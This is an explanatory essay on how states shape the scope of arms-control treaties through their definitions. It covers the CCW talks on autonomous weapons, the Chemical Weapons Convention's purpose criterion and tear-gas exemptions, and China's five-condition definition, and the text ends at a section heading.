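# How states use treaty definitions in negotiations over autonomous weapons and frontier AI

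## What a treaty definition does and how a state can use it

A treaty definition determines what an international agreement covers. In arms control, it determines which weapons the parties must ban or limit and which they remain free to build. A government can publicly endorse a ban and keep its own weapons programme if the definition excludes that programme.

Autonomous weapons are, roughly, weapons that find and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. States have discussed them since 2014 and still disagree about which weapons the term covers. Proposals to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar problem because that term has no agreed legal meaning. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiation is complete, is an older case for comparison.

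The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has a general framework and five protocols on particular types of weapon. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 and was chaired by in den Bosch from 2024 to 2026. Non-parties, international organizations and campaign groups may also attend, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Decisions need consensus, so a single party can block a text. In November 2026, for example, Russia refused the word "negotiate" and the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus,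 an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### Scope and obligation

A treaty that restricts a weapon needs a definition and obligations. The definition fixes the scope, meaning the things the obligations apply to. Other articles contain the obligations, which state what a party may not do with those things or must do before using them.

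The Group's own drafts follow this division. Box I of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional version that later drafts replaced, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and supporting technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out those tasks. The prohibitions are in Box III, and they cover only some of the systems that Box I describes. An armed force may not use systems that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, or otherwise cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. It may use the rest on conditions. For instance, it should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and either be able to deactivate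 the weapon in time or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.

A weapon can therefore fall within the definition and stay legal, so a state that wants to protect a programme can either try to keep it outside the definition or accept the definition and try to weaken the rules for the weapons it covers. Shortly before the Group finished in September 2026, the Chair deleted a paragraph on manufacture, which removed a duty but left the same weapons within the definition. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" in the paragraph, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records the Chair's explanation and Austria's regret at the deletion.

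How much a definition matters depends on the obligations attached to it. The main prohibitions in Box III largely restate what humanitarian law already forbids for every weapon, so a state whose weapon met the description in Box I would have lost little. Delegations still argued over Box I word by word, most likely because a later treaty could reuse that description and attach stricter obligations to it.

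### Definitions and the texts that resemble them

The Group produced a working characterization, a provisional, non-binding description of the subject that lets talks proceed. According to the United Nations transcript of an earlier sitting in the same session, Czechia welcomed the term on the grounds that the text served to identify the systems under discussion and did not establish a legal definition. Later in the week, France reminded delegates that the Group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The December 2025 draft also left the description open to revision, including the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A delegation could therefore accept a broad description in Geneva and still plan to narrow it when a treaty came up for negotiation.

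An exclusion clause removes some systems from a definition that would otherwise cover them. A treaty might define autonomous weapons broadly and then exclude weapons that defend a ship against missiles. The clause is part of the agreed text and applies equally to every party.

A reservation applies only to the state that makes it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines it in its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) as a unilateral statement by which a state, when it signs, ratifies or joins a treaty, "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" as they apply to that state. In an interpretative statement, which the Commission calls an "interpretative declaration", a state purports only to specify or clarify what the treaty, or some provision of it, means or covers. The difference can be smaller in practice than these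 definitions suggest. A United Nations report for the Commission observes that an interpretative declaration does not, "at least openly", purport to change the treaty's legal effects for the state that makes it.

On 4 September 2026, before the report's adoption, Türkiye's delegate told the Group that Türkiye read the characterization as descriptive, read "must" as a reference to obligations each state already had, and did not read the passages on human control as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate also asked that the statement go into the official record. The report is not a treaty, so this was not an interpretative declaration in the Commission's sense, but Türkiye can use it in the same way, by pointing to its own reading if anyone later cites the text against it.

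Making a reservation or an interpretative statement puts a state at a disadvantage, because it shows other governments exactly where the state wants freedom to act. A state that has secured a narrow definition needs neither. It can sign the whole treaty without comment and continue the activities that the definition leaves out.

### Three kinds of definition

A school that wants to keep knives out could define what it bans in three ways. A capability-based definition covers a thing because of what it is able to do. If the school bans every object that can cut a person, it bans both an antique dagger and the scissors in the art room. A design-based definition covers a thing because of what its makers designed it to do. If the school bans objects designed to cut a person, the dagger is still banned but the scissors are allowed, however sharp they are. A use-based definition covers a thing because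 of how, or for what purpose, someone uses or intends to use it. If the school bans any object that someone carries in order to cut a person, a history teacher may bring in the dagger to show a class, but a pupil who pockets the scissors for a fight breaks the rule.

The three rules apply to the same objects, but the first depends on a property of the object, the second on the original maker's intention, and the third on the intention of whoever has the object today. The first rule also covers harmless objects. A manufacturer can avoid the second by describing a product differently, and under the third a dangerous object stays lawful until someone intends to do harm with it.

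The verb in a weapons text often determines whether a definition is based on capability ("can attack"), design ("designed to attack") or use ("used to attack"). The Group's 2026 characterization is capability-based, after a dispute in which India asked to replace "can" with "designed to".

### Six test systems

Six test systems, some close to weapons already in service, bring out most of what a change of wording does.

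- A ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles.
- A fire-and-forget missile steers itself to a target that the pilot picked before launch.
- A loitering munition, which is a flying weapon that waits or searches over an area before it strikes, looks for radars and attacks one that it finds.
- A border sentry gun can fire alone, but its owner has set it to ask an operator first.
- A piece of software recommends targets, and a human approves or rejects each one.
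- A small drone flies under a pilot's guidance until a software update switches it to searching for targets itself.

The Israeli-made Harpy is a well-known loitering munition. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, and dives when it finds a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided in advance that active enemy radars are military objectives and have set how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the particular radar it hits.

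A definition that covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without human intervention" includes the sentry gun, because the gun is able to fire alone even if its owner has set it to require an operator's approval. Without the word "can", the definition would cover weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes autonomous weapons this way, though for general readers and not as treaty language. Read literally, this version excludes the gun as long as an operator has to approve every shot. It covers the gun once the owner changes the setting, which might happen in the first hour of a war. A state that had lined a frontier with such guns would have good reason to prefer the version without "can".

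Whether a definition covers a fire-and-forget missile can depend on the word "and". The pilot identifies and selects the target, and the missile only engages it. A definition limited to weapons that identify, select *and* engage targets on their own therefore excludes the missile. Replacing "and" with "or" would include it, along with every similar missile in the world's air forces. The Group debated whether to make the three functions cumulative or alternative. Sari thinks the alternative version would not have achieved much in the text then under discussion, because another sentence excluded weapons attacking a target that a human had already determined, which would have excluded the missile anyway. A delegation that loses the argument over one word may therefore still recover its position in another sentence.

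### What a state gains, and what may only be a disagreement about words

A state gains from a definition that covers its rivals' systems but not its own. Treaties bind all their parties alike, so a delegate cannot propose a rule against one named country's weapons. The delegate has to find a trait that separates the rivals' weapons from those of the delegate's own state, such as whether a weapon is defensive, already exists, or searches for its targets.

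Suppose one country's navy has automatic guns on every ship but no loitering munitions, and a neighbour's has loitering munitions but no automatic guns. The first country would benefit from a definition limited to weapons that search an area, while the neighbour would prefer one that covers any weapon that opens fire without an order. Each could defend its wording entirely as a way to protect civilians, and might believe that argument.

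Consensus limits how far a state can use a definition this way, because the neighbour can also veto the text. A definition that covers one powerful state's weapons but not another's is unlikely to be adopted, and the wording that is adopted is more likely to exclude both.

Some delegates speak openly about these interests. Bangladesh told the Group that arms control "is rarely an act of goodwill" and that states restrain weapons when this serves their security better than keeping them. Czechia asked for care so that the characterization would not automatically cover air and missile defences or the systems that protect armoured vehicles against incoming fire, a concern that applies directly to the ship's gun. In den Bosch listed the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points in the talks, and thought many states, if not all, wanted some of the capabilities that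 autonomous weapons promise. A state that proposes a broad definition may also be serving its own interests. If it has no such weapons and plans none, it gives up nothing by asking for the widest scope, while its better-armed neighbours may give up a good deal.

Many disputes over treaty wording have no evident connection to the weapons a state owns. According to its Chair, the Group spent considerable time on the phrase "functionally integrated", which described the relationship between a weapon and its electronics. Mexico wanted to keep it because the parts of a system need not be physically joined. The United States proposed a different phrase, which South Korea saw as a simple clarification. New Zealand would accept almost any wording as long as it conveyed that the parts worked together. The Chair concluded that delegations agreed on the phrase's purpose, that it might sound different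 in different languages, and that "operate together" could replace it.

Other disagreements arise because the thing being defined has no sharp boundary. Sari argues that selecting a target has many stages, in which people choose the category of target, build the profile that a sensor will match, and set the level of confidence, and then the machine picks out the individual object. Two lawyers who want the same weapons covered can still disagree over whether the machine has "selected" anything. The Group dropped "identify" from its draft in May 2025 and restored it that December.

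Ireland told the final session that it was futile to look for a watertight characterization before negotiations had begun, and doubted whether such precise language existed. In the same speech, it opposed the "designed to" wording as a loophole. Both points may well be right, but they are hard to separate in practice, because when no exact wording is available, a government that wants a loophole can present it as an honest drafting difficulty.

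## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban defined by purpose

Many chemicals that can kill people also have everyday civilian uses, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not separate weapons from industrial goods by describing the substances alone. They chose a definition that depends mainly on purpose. It covers far more than a list of substances could have, although a few governments used the treaty's permitted purposes to protect practices they wanted to keep.

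The Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. States began discussing a complete ban in 1961 and negotiating one under a formal mandate in 1983, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), by the negotiating committee's chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany. The Conference, a standing forum in Geneva that, like the CCW, decides by consensus, completed the text in August 1992, and the treaty took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the treaty.

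### How Article II works

Article II starts from the term "toxic chemical", which means any chemical that can, through its chemical action on life processes, cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals. This definition is based on capability and is very wide, covering nerve agents, chlorine, many anaesthetics and tear gas. A "precursor" is any chemical that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, which includes raw materials.

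A treaty that banned all toxic chemicals would have shut down waterworks and hospitals. The Convention avoids this through its general purpose criterion, which makes every toxic chemical and precursor a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". In *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, an editorial in the specialist bulletin they ran, Meselson and Perry Robinson (1994) called this criterion the heart of the treaty.

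The Chemical Weapons Convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it. A government with tanks of a nerve-agent precursor therefore needs a lawful purpose that accounts for them. If the negotiators had instead banned toxic chemicals "intended for warfare", an accusing state would have had to show a hostile intention.

Article II lists the permitted purposes in four groups:

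- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as the testing of gas masks
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity "as a method of warfare", which lets an army keep poisonous rocket fuel
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes"

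The lawyer Abram Chayes, the biochemist Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith showed how the parts of the definition fit together in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Suppose a state has a stockpile of howitzer shells loaded with tear gas. Tear gas temporarily incapacitates people, so it is a toxic chemical, and the state needs a permitted purpose for the shells. They have no industrial or medical use. A few might help to train troops to operate in contaminated air, but training does not require a stockpile. The shells have no obvious military use other than chemical warfare, and police do not use howitzers for crowd control. The shells are therefore chemical weapons, although the same substance in a police officer's spray can is not.

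The condition on types and quantities matters most in that example because inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can count shells and compare the number with what the stated purpose requires.

Article II also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals, along with equipment designed for use with them. Design decides the status of this hardware, so the definition applies even to an empty shell. The Convention therefore uses all three kinds of definition, with purpose deciding the status of the chemicals.

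A ban defined by purpose would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons, which have no civilian use to protect. Such a treaty might forbid every weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, except where its owner intended it for a permitted purpose such as stopping incoming missiles. The ship's gun would be lawful. The loitering munition that hunts radars would be unlawful unless the permitted purposes included suppressing air defences, and states that own such weapons would surely ask for that exception. The legality of the sentry gun and the updatable drone would depend on how their owner planned to set the software, which inspectors could not infer from the weapons' type or number. Delegations would argue less about the definition and more about the list of purposes, as they did over chemicals.

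### Why the negotiators did not rely on a list

A closed list of forbidden substances would have been easier to apply, but some chemicals that armies had used as poison gas also have civilian uses. Chlorine disinfects water, and phosgene is used to make plastics. Listing them would have banned those uses too, and omitting them would have left both gases available to any army.

A list also covers only what its drafters know about. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on chlorine attacks, the Convention uses the criterion to cover future chemicals as well as past and present ones. For example, Soviet chemists had developed the nerve agents called Novichoks in secret, and none were on the Convention's schedules in 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. The criterion still covered the substance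 because it had no permitted purpose there. The parties agreed to add Novichoks to the schedules only in November 2019.

Chlorine is still not listed in any of the Convention's schedules. It becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people. The OPCW's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force did this at Douma in April 2018.

### The schedules and the inspections

The Convention's three schedules are lists of chemicals that determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. Readers sometimes mistake them for the definition of a chemical weapon. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention, lists toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility as the grounds for selecting the chemicals. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, and a party may hold at most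 one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk.

Von Wagner told the negotiating committee that checks would be more intensive where that seemed necessary and less so where the risk was lower, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) records. The Verification Annex puts this into numbers. The main thresholds, in amounts per year, are these:

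| Category | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Mustard gas | 100 grams, for research and medical laboratories | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most unscheduled organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol is a dual-use chemical. Manufacturers use it in ballpoint inks and textile dyeing, but it is also the immediate precursor of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with more than a thousand tonnes of it while Iraqi forces were attacking Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians with mustard gas. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

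Suppose an ink factory consumes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Because this is more than one tonne, the factory's government has to declare the plant and report how much it used and how much it expects to use next year. Because it is also more than ten tonnes, OPCW inspectors may visit, normally with at least 48 hours' notice. They look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals and compare purchases, stocks and ink production with the declared figures. If the ink accounts for only seven of the 12 tonnes, the factory has to explain the other five. The inspectors can do this without establishing what anyone at the factory intends. The method would be hard to copy for AI, because software leaves no comparable record of material used.

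A factory that uses 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year is below both thresholds, although that amount could yield about a tonne of mustard gas. Article II, however, has no minimum quantity, so even a kilogram of thiodiglycol is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to make mustard gas from it. The thresholds limit only what inspectors routinely see, so the Convention's negotiators could exempt small users from reporting without exempting them from the ban.

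Challenge inspections cover whatever routine checks miss, and a party can demand one at any site on another party's territory. Von Wagner hoped that the industry checks would minimize the need for them. No party requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

### The quarrel over tear gas before 1992

The permission for law enforcement has caused more trouble than the other permitted purposes, and the disagreement behind it predates the Convention. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) explains that the Protocol, as part of the laws of war, did not stop states from acquiring or stockpiling such gases. Governments disagreed about whether "other gases" included the irritants that police use against crowds. *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals?* (1992), an editorial in Meselson and Perry Robinson's bulletin,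 reports that most countries that had taken a position thought it did. The United States and Australia had disagreed since the Vietnam War, in which American forces used the tear gas CS on a large scale.

The editorial also noted that armies had used irritants in the First World War, in Ethiopia from 1935, in China from 1937, in Yemen in 1963, and in the war between Iran and Iraq. Armies used them mainly to make ordinary firepower more effective, and from the First World War onwards irritants came before every significant outbreak of lethal chemical warfare. That sequence explains why many governments saw irritants as more than a police matter, although it does not prove that tear gas causes escalation, and Vietnam is a counterexample.

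The American position had held up the country's own acceptance of the Protocol. President Nixon's administration sent the treaty to the Senate in August 1970, and the Foreign Relations Committee held it for more than four years because it was uneasy with the claim that tear gas and herbicides lay outside the treaty. Meselson told this history to the committee at a hearing in May 1992, printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). The administration finally kept its reading of the Protocol and promised to limit what American forces would do. Executive Order 11850, which President Ford signed on 8 April 1975, renounced first use of riot control agents in war except in defensive situations such as:

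- controlling riots, including riots by prisoners of war, in areas under direct American control
- reducing civilian casualties where an enemy uses civilians to mask or screen an attack
- rescuing downed aircrews and escaping prisoners in remote places
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups

Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, told the Senate that under the policy troops could not, for example, use tear gas to support an assault on fortified positions, drive an enemy out of bunkers and tunnels, or suppress fire around helicopter landing zones.

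Meselson testified that in 17 years American forces had very rarely done what the order allowed. If he was right, the permitted uses had little practical importance. He also quoted an army study of CS in Vietnam, finished in 1973. Tear gas was popularly expected to spare civilians mixed in with enemy troops, but the study found that "this has not been the case".

### What each side wanted in the final months

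The American draft of April 1984 went well beyond the order of 1975 by exempting from the whole treaty any non-lethal chemicals that a party used for domestic law enforcement and riot control. Australia proposed a similar exemption in a draft of March 1992 and named the tear gases CN, CS and CR as examples. Under either text, once a chemical counted as a police agent, an army could have produced it, loaded it into shells and fired it in battle without breaking the treaty.

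Meselson pointed out that this would give every other country freedoms that the President's order denied to American troops. He also thought nobody could say which chemicals would be exempt, because police practice differed between countries and "non-lethal" had no firm technical meaning. The committee's chairman asked him whether it was not better to be incapacitated than killed. Meselson replied that soldiers keep their lethal weapons and use the gas to make them more effective. Michael Krepon, president of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, disagreed. He thought the 1975 settlement had already shown that not every battlefield use was an unnecessary evil.

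By then the negotiators in Geneva were discussing several possible exemptions. The narrowest, already in the draft, allowed only domestic law enforcement and riot control. A broader one added uses in areas that a state clearly controlled, such as a prisoner-of-war camp. A third also allowed rescues and the separation of civilians from attackers in a war zone. The broadest was the full exemption that the United States and Australia had proposed. The 1992 editorial expressed doubt that any government, including those two, wanted unrestricted use in war.

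Von Wagner warned in his explanatory note that, under a wide exemption, the irritants used by police forces everywhere could develop into a new generation of chemical weapons. States would then have trouble telling "real" chemical weapons from "non-lethal" ones, and telling apart the military units that used each.

On 4 June 1992 a group of developing countries submitted joint papers on scope and definitions. The committee's report names eleven sponsors, including China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan, while von Wagner's note counts twelve. Five days later the committee set up new negotiations on Articles I and II under Paul O'Sullivan of Australia. The Egyptian and Canadian ambassadors were the main advocates for the competing positions. Delegations came close to consensus only in the last week, once they accepted that the treaty should ban any method of warfare that depends on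 the toxicity of chemicals. The solution drew largely on the developing countries' paper.

The result was paragraph 5 of Article I, which forbids the parties to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Article II defines a riot control agent as any chemical not listed in a schedule that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Some delegations did not want to declare these agents at all, while others asked for toxicity data and details of the munitions. The compromise requires a state to declare only which chemicals it holds for riot control, not how much of each.

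The United States therefore lost the complete exemption, but Chayes, Meselson and Smith judged that the Convention permitted virtually every use of riot control agents that the United States then intended. China, Mexico and their co-sponsors got an explicit ban on tear gas in war, and police forces everywhere kept their stocks.

### How "domestic" moved

Another change received much less attention. Von Wagner's working text of May 1992 had permitted "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control", while the final treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". "Domestic" now describes only riot control, and the treaty does not define "law enforcement". The phrase exempts a whole field of state activity without setting its limits, as a defence exemption does in an AI agreement.

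Meselson and Perry Robinson used the negotiating history to explain the change. A minority of countries wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went, or might appear to go, beyond ordinary policing. Others wanted to allow only domestic use. One country also "needed to protect its practice" of executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. They did not name it, but it was almost certainly the United States, where several states used lethal injection or gas chambers. The August deadline then forced a compromise that left the meaning open.

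Mexico's delegation complained about how this happened. In a statement in the committee's report, Mexico said that an amendment on the permitted purposes was "not freely considered", although it was convinced that the amendment had extensive support. It added that an open discussion would have revealed where the opposition came from. Mexico nevertheless urged the Conference to approve the treaty, because delay might put the progress already made at risk.

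The treaty regulates riot control agents more strictly than chemicals a state says it holds for other law enforcement purposes. A riot control agent must have short-lived effects, and the state must declare the agent's name. For the other chemicals, the treaty specifically excludes only Schedule 1 substances, and the state need not declare even their names. The limits on type and quantity and the ban on chemical warfare still apply, but other parties have little information with which to check compliance.

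### Herbicides and the preamble

Chemicals that kill only plants fall outside Article II, which defines a toxic chemical as one that harms humans or animals. American aircraft had sprayed herbicides over forests and crops in Vietnam, and several delegations wanted the treaty to forbid this. They obtained a paragraph in the preamble recognizing that existing agreements and principles of law prohibit the use of herbicides as a method of warfare.

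A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty but does not itself create duties. That paragraph therefore does not require any party to declare herbicides or open herbicide plants to inspection, and a government can still argue that the older agreements prohibit very little. The United States gave up nothing, because the 1975 order had already renounced the first use of herbicides in war, and its exception for clearing vegetation inside American bases and around their immediate perimeters survived. Cuba told the committee that it regretted the outcome and hoped for a definitive solution that September at a conference on the treaty banning hostile modification of the environment.

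### Two readings of the same compromise

After the treaty opened for signature in 1993, American officials read the tear gas provisions narrowly. Stephen Ledogar, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate in 1994 that the treaty bans riot control agents as a method of warfare but that "they themselves are not considered chemical weapons". On this reading, the criterion and its limits on types and quantities do not apply to riot control agents, and a state may stockpile tear gas shells as long as it does not fire them in war.

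Chayes, Meselson and Smith rejected Ledogar's reading. Riot control agents cause temporary incapacitation, so they meet the definition of a toxic chemical, which makes no exception for them. They explained the separate ban in Article I as an extra safeguard against repeating the argument over the 1925 Protocol. The British government took a similar position. According to Hansard, the record of the British parliament, ministers told Lord Kennet that the treaty does not prohibit chemicals for domestic riot control provided that the types and quantities fit that purpose. Chayes, Meselson and Smith have the better reading of the text, since Ledogar's would let an army prepare for a kind of warfare that the treaty forbids.

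The Senate protected the American position when it approved the Convention in April 1997. It required the President to certify that the treaty did not restrict American use of riot control agents in certain peacekeeping operations, even against combatants, and told him not to weaken the 1975 order. Because the Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, the Senate framed these conditions as an understanding of what the treaty already meant. *From irritant to tear-gas*, a history of these weapons, argues that the United States still identifies battlefield roles for irritants and that this breaches the Convention.

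### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces released a chemical aerosol into the building and then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most from the chemical. *"Law Enforcement" and the CWC* (2002), a December editorial, reported that the chemical was an opioid of the fentanyl group, a class of drugs that the US and other militaries had long studied as possible incapacitants. British government chemists later found traces of two such drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

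An opioid that stops people breathing is a toxic chemical. It is not a riot control agent, because its effects do not fade soon after exposure. Russia could still describe the operation as law enforcement, since its forces were acting on Russian territory against people who had broken Russian criminal law. The drug was not on Schedule 1, and Russia had no duty to declare it in advance. On the widest reading of "law enforcement", the operation was lawful.

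It would have been unlawful under a guideline that Chayes, Meselson and Smith had proposed six years earlier. They argued that, except for chemicals used in executions, a chemical is of a type consistent with law enforcement only if it meets the definition of a riot control agent. The parties never adopted the guideline. The 2002 editorial made a more modest proposal, that states declare the chemicals they held for law enforcement so that secrecy would not feed suspicion and revive interest in chemical weapons.

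For years the parties did not settle the matter. Their 2013 review conference dropped a section on incapacitating chemicals from its final document, as Williams reported for the news site SciDev.Net. *Stop Turning a Blind Eye to Tear Gas Misuse* (Crowley, 2018) found that no OPCW policymaking body had yet addressed the scope of "law enforcement".

### The 2021 decision

On 1 December 2021 the parties adopted an understanding on drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl and its relatives. It states that using these drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort. Two of the three had been among the governments that asked for the widest exemption in 1992, and they now wanted to narrow it. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against.

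The understanding removes the legal argument for another operation like the one in Moscow, at least for governments that accept it. Its effect on other governments is uncertain. Only 85 of the Convention's 193 parties voted for it, and a state that voted against it can argue that a majority may not change a treaty's meaning without amending the treaty. The decision covers only aerosol use, so it does not affect execution by lethal injection, and it does not define law enforcement for any other chemical.

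### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested the ban on riot control agents in war. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using them against Ukrainian troops, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The OPCW then sent teams to Ukraine at the government's request. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, it confirmed the riot control agent CS in samples from the front, including a grenade and soil from a trench. The teams had no mandate to establish who had used the gas. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use of chemical agents had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

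The definitions cause little difficulty here. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it cannot be a riot control agent, and gassing soldiers in a trench is not domestic policing. The treaty forbids it even on Ledogar's reading. If the accusations are correct, Russia broke a clear rule, and tighter wording in Article I would not have prevented this.

The exemption may still have made the attacks easier to prepare. A state can lawfully buy tear gas and grenades for its police and has to declare only the name of the chemical, so other governments have no routine way to notice when the state stocks more than its police need or moves stocks to the army.

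### Did the exemptions buy membership?

Defenders of the compromise can point to the Convention's wide membership. It has 193 parties, and only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student conferences. Almost every country's police use tear gas, and few governments would have joined a treaty that banned this. The United States could also have blocked the text, because the negotiators worked by consensus. Instead it promised within a week to sign, in the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Even then, the Senate approved the treaty by only 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and a complete ban on military use of tear gas could well have lost those seven votes.

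This is a good argument for permitting riot control, but a much weaker one for leaving "law enforcement" undefined. A narrow clause could have protected executions, and Chayes, Meselson and Smith drafted one that allowed chemicals outside Schedule 1 for carrying out a court's sentence. Requiring states to name their law-enforcement chemicals would not have banned any permitted use. The 2002 editorial attributed the lack of such a requirement to a shortage of time before the deadline, and nothing in the committee's report suggests that any government would have refused to sign unless it could keep these chemicals secret.

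The membership figures do not settle the question either, because states had other reasons to join. Since 2000, for instance, the treaty has barred its parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol with countries outside it, which gave any state with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join. The committee's report names eleven countries as sponsors of the stricter text on scope. All but Egypt eventually joined, and Egypt says it objects to Israel's nuclear programme.

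## Definitions so demanding that no existing weapon meets them

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons very broadly and then exempts certain purposes. In the early talks on autonomous weapons, several governments instead proposed definitions so narrow that they needed no exemptions, because no existing weapon met them.

The usual method is to require a weapon to meet several conditions at once. If a treaty covers weapons that are lethal and autonomous, adding a third condition, such as an ability to learn, can only remove weapons from the definition. If there are 160 types of weapon and each of five conditions removes half of those left, only five types remain. If no weapon meets one of the conditions, the definition covers no weapons, however broad the other four are.

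Each condition can look reasonable on its own, since governments have good grounds to worry about weapons that nobody can stop and about weapons that kill indiscriminately. A treaty could cover both kinds by joining the conditions with "or", but joining them with "and" limits it to weapons that have both faults.

### China's five characteristics

The best-known stacked definition comes from a position paper that China gave the Group of Governmental Experts in April 2018. Elsa Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five characteristics that China attributed to a lethal autonomous weapon system:

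- lethality
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task"
- impossibility of termination, so that "once started there is no way to terminate the device"
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets"
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations"

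A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a new CCW protocol to ban the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". China was the first permanent member of the Security Council to endorse a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organizations, counted it among 26 states that supported one. But the delegation stressed that its ban would apply only to use, which would leave every country free to develop and build the weapons.

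The table below applies China's five conditions to the six test systems, taking the drone as it is after its software update.

| System | Lethal | No human in the whole task | No way to stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Yes | No | Often yes | No | No |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Arguable | Depends on the model | No | No |
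| Border sentry gun | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Target-recommending software | No | No | No | No | No |
| Updated drone | Yes | Arguable | Depends on its radio link | No | No |

No system meets more than three conditions, and none meets either of the last two. Each weapon attacks only what its sensors or operators have picked out. Engineers gave the drone its new ability by rewriting its software, so it did not learn anything by itself.

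Some entries are arguable because China left key words open to interpretation. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, points out that a "task" could mean deciding once to fire, acquiring one target or completing an entire mission. The ship's gun acts without a human if the task is one decision to fire, but not if it is the whole mission, because a sailor has already intervened by switching the gun on. Wyatt also reads the lethality condition as excluding weapons built mainly to destroy vehicles or munitions, which would exclude the ship's gun because it shoots at missiles.

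### The off-switch

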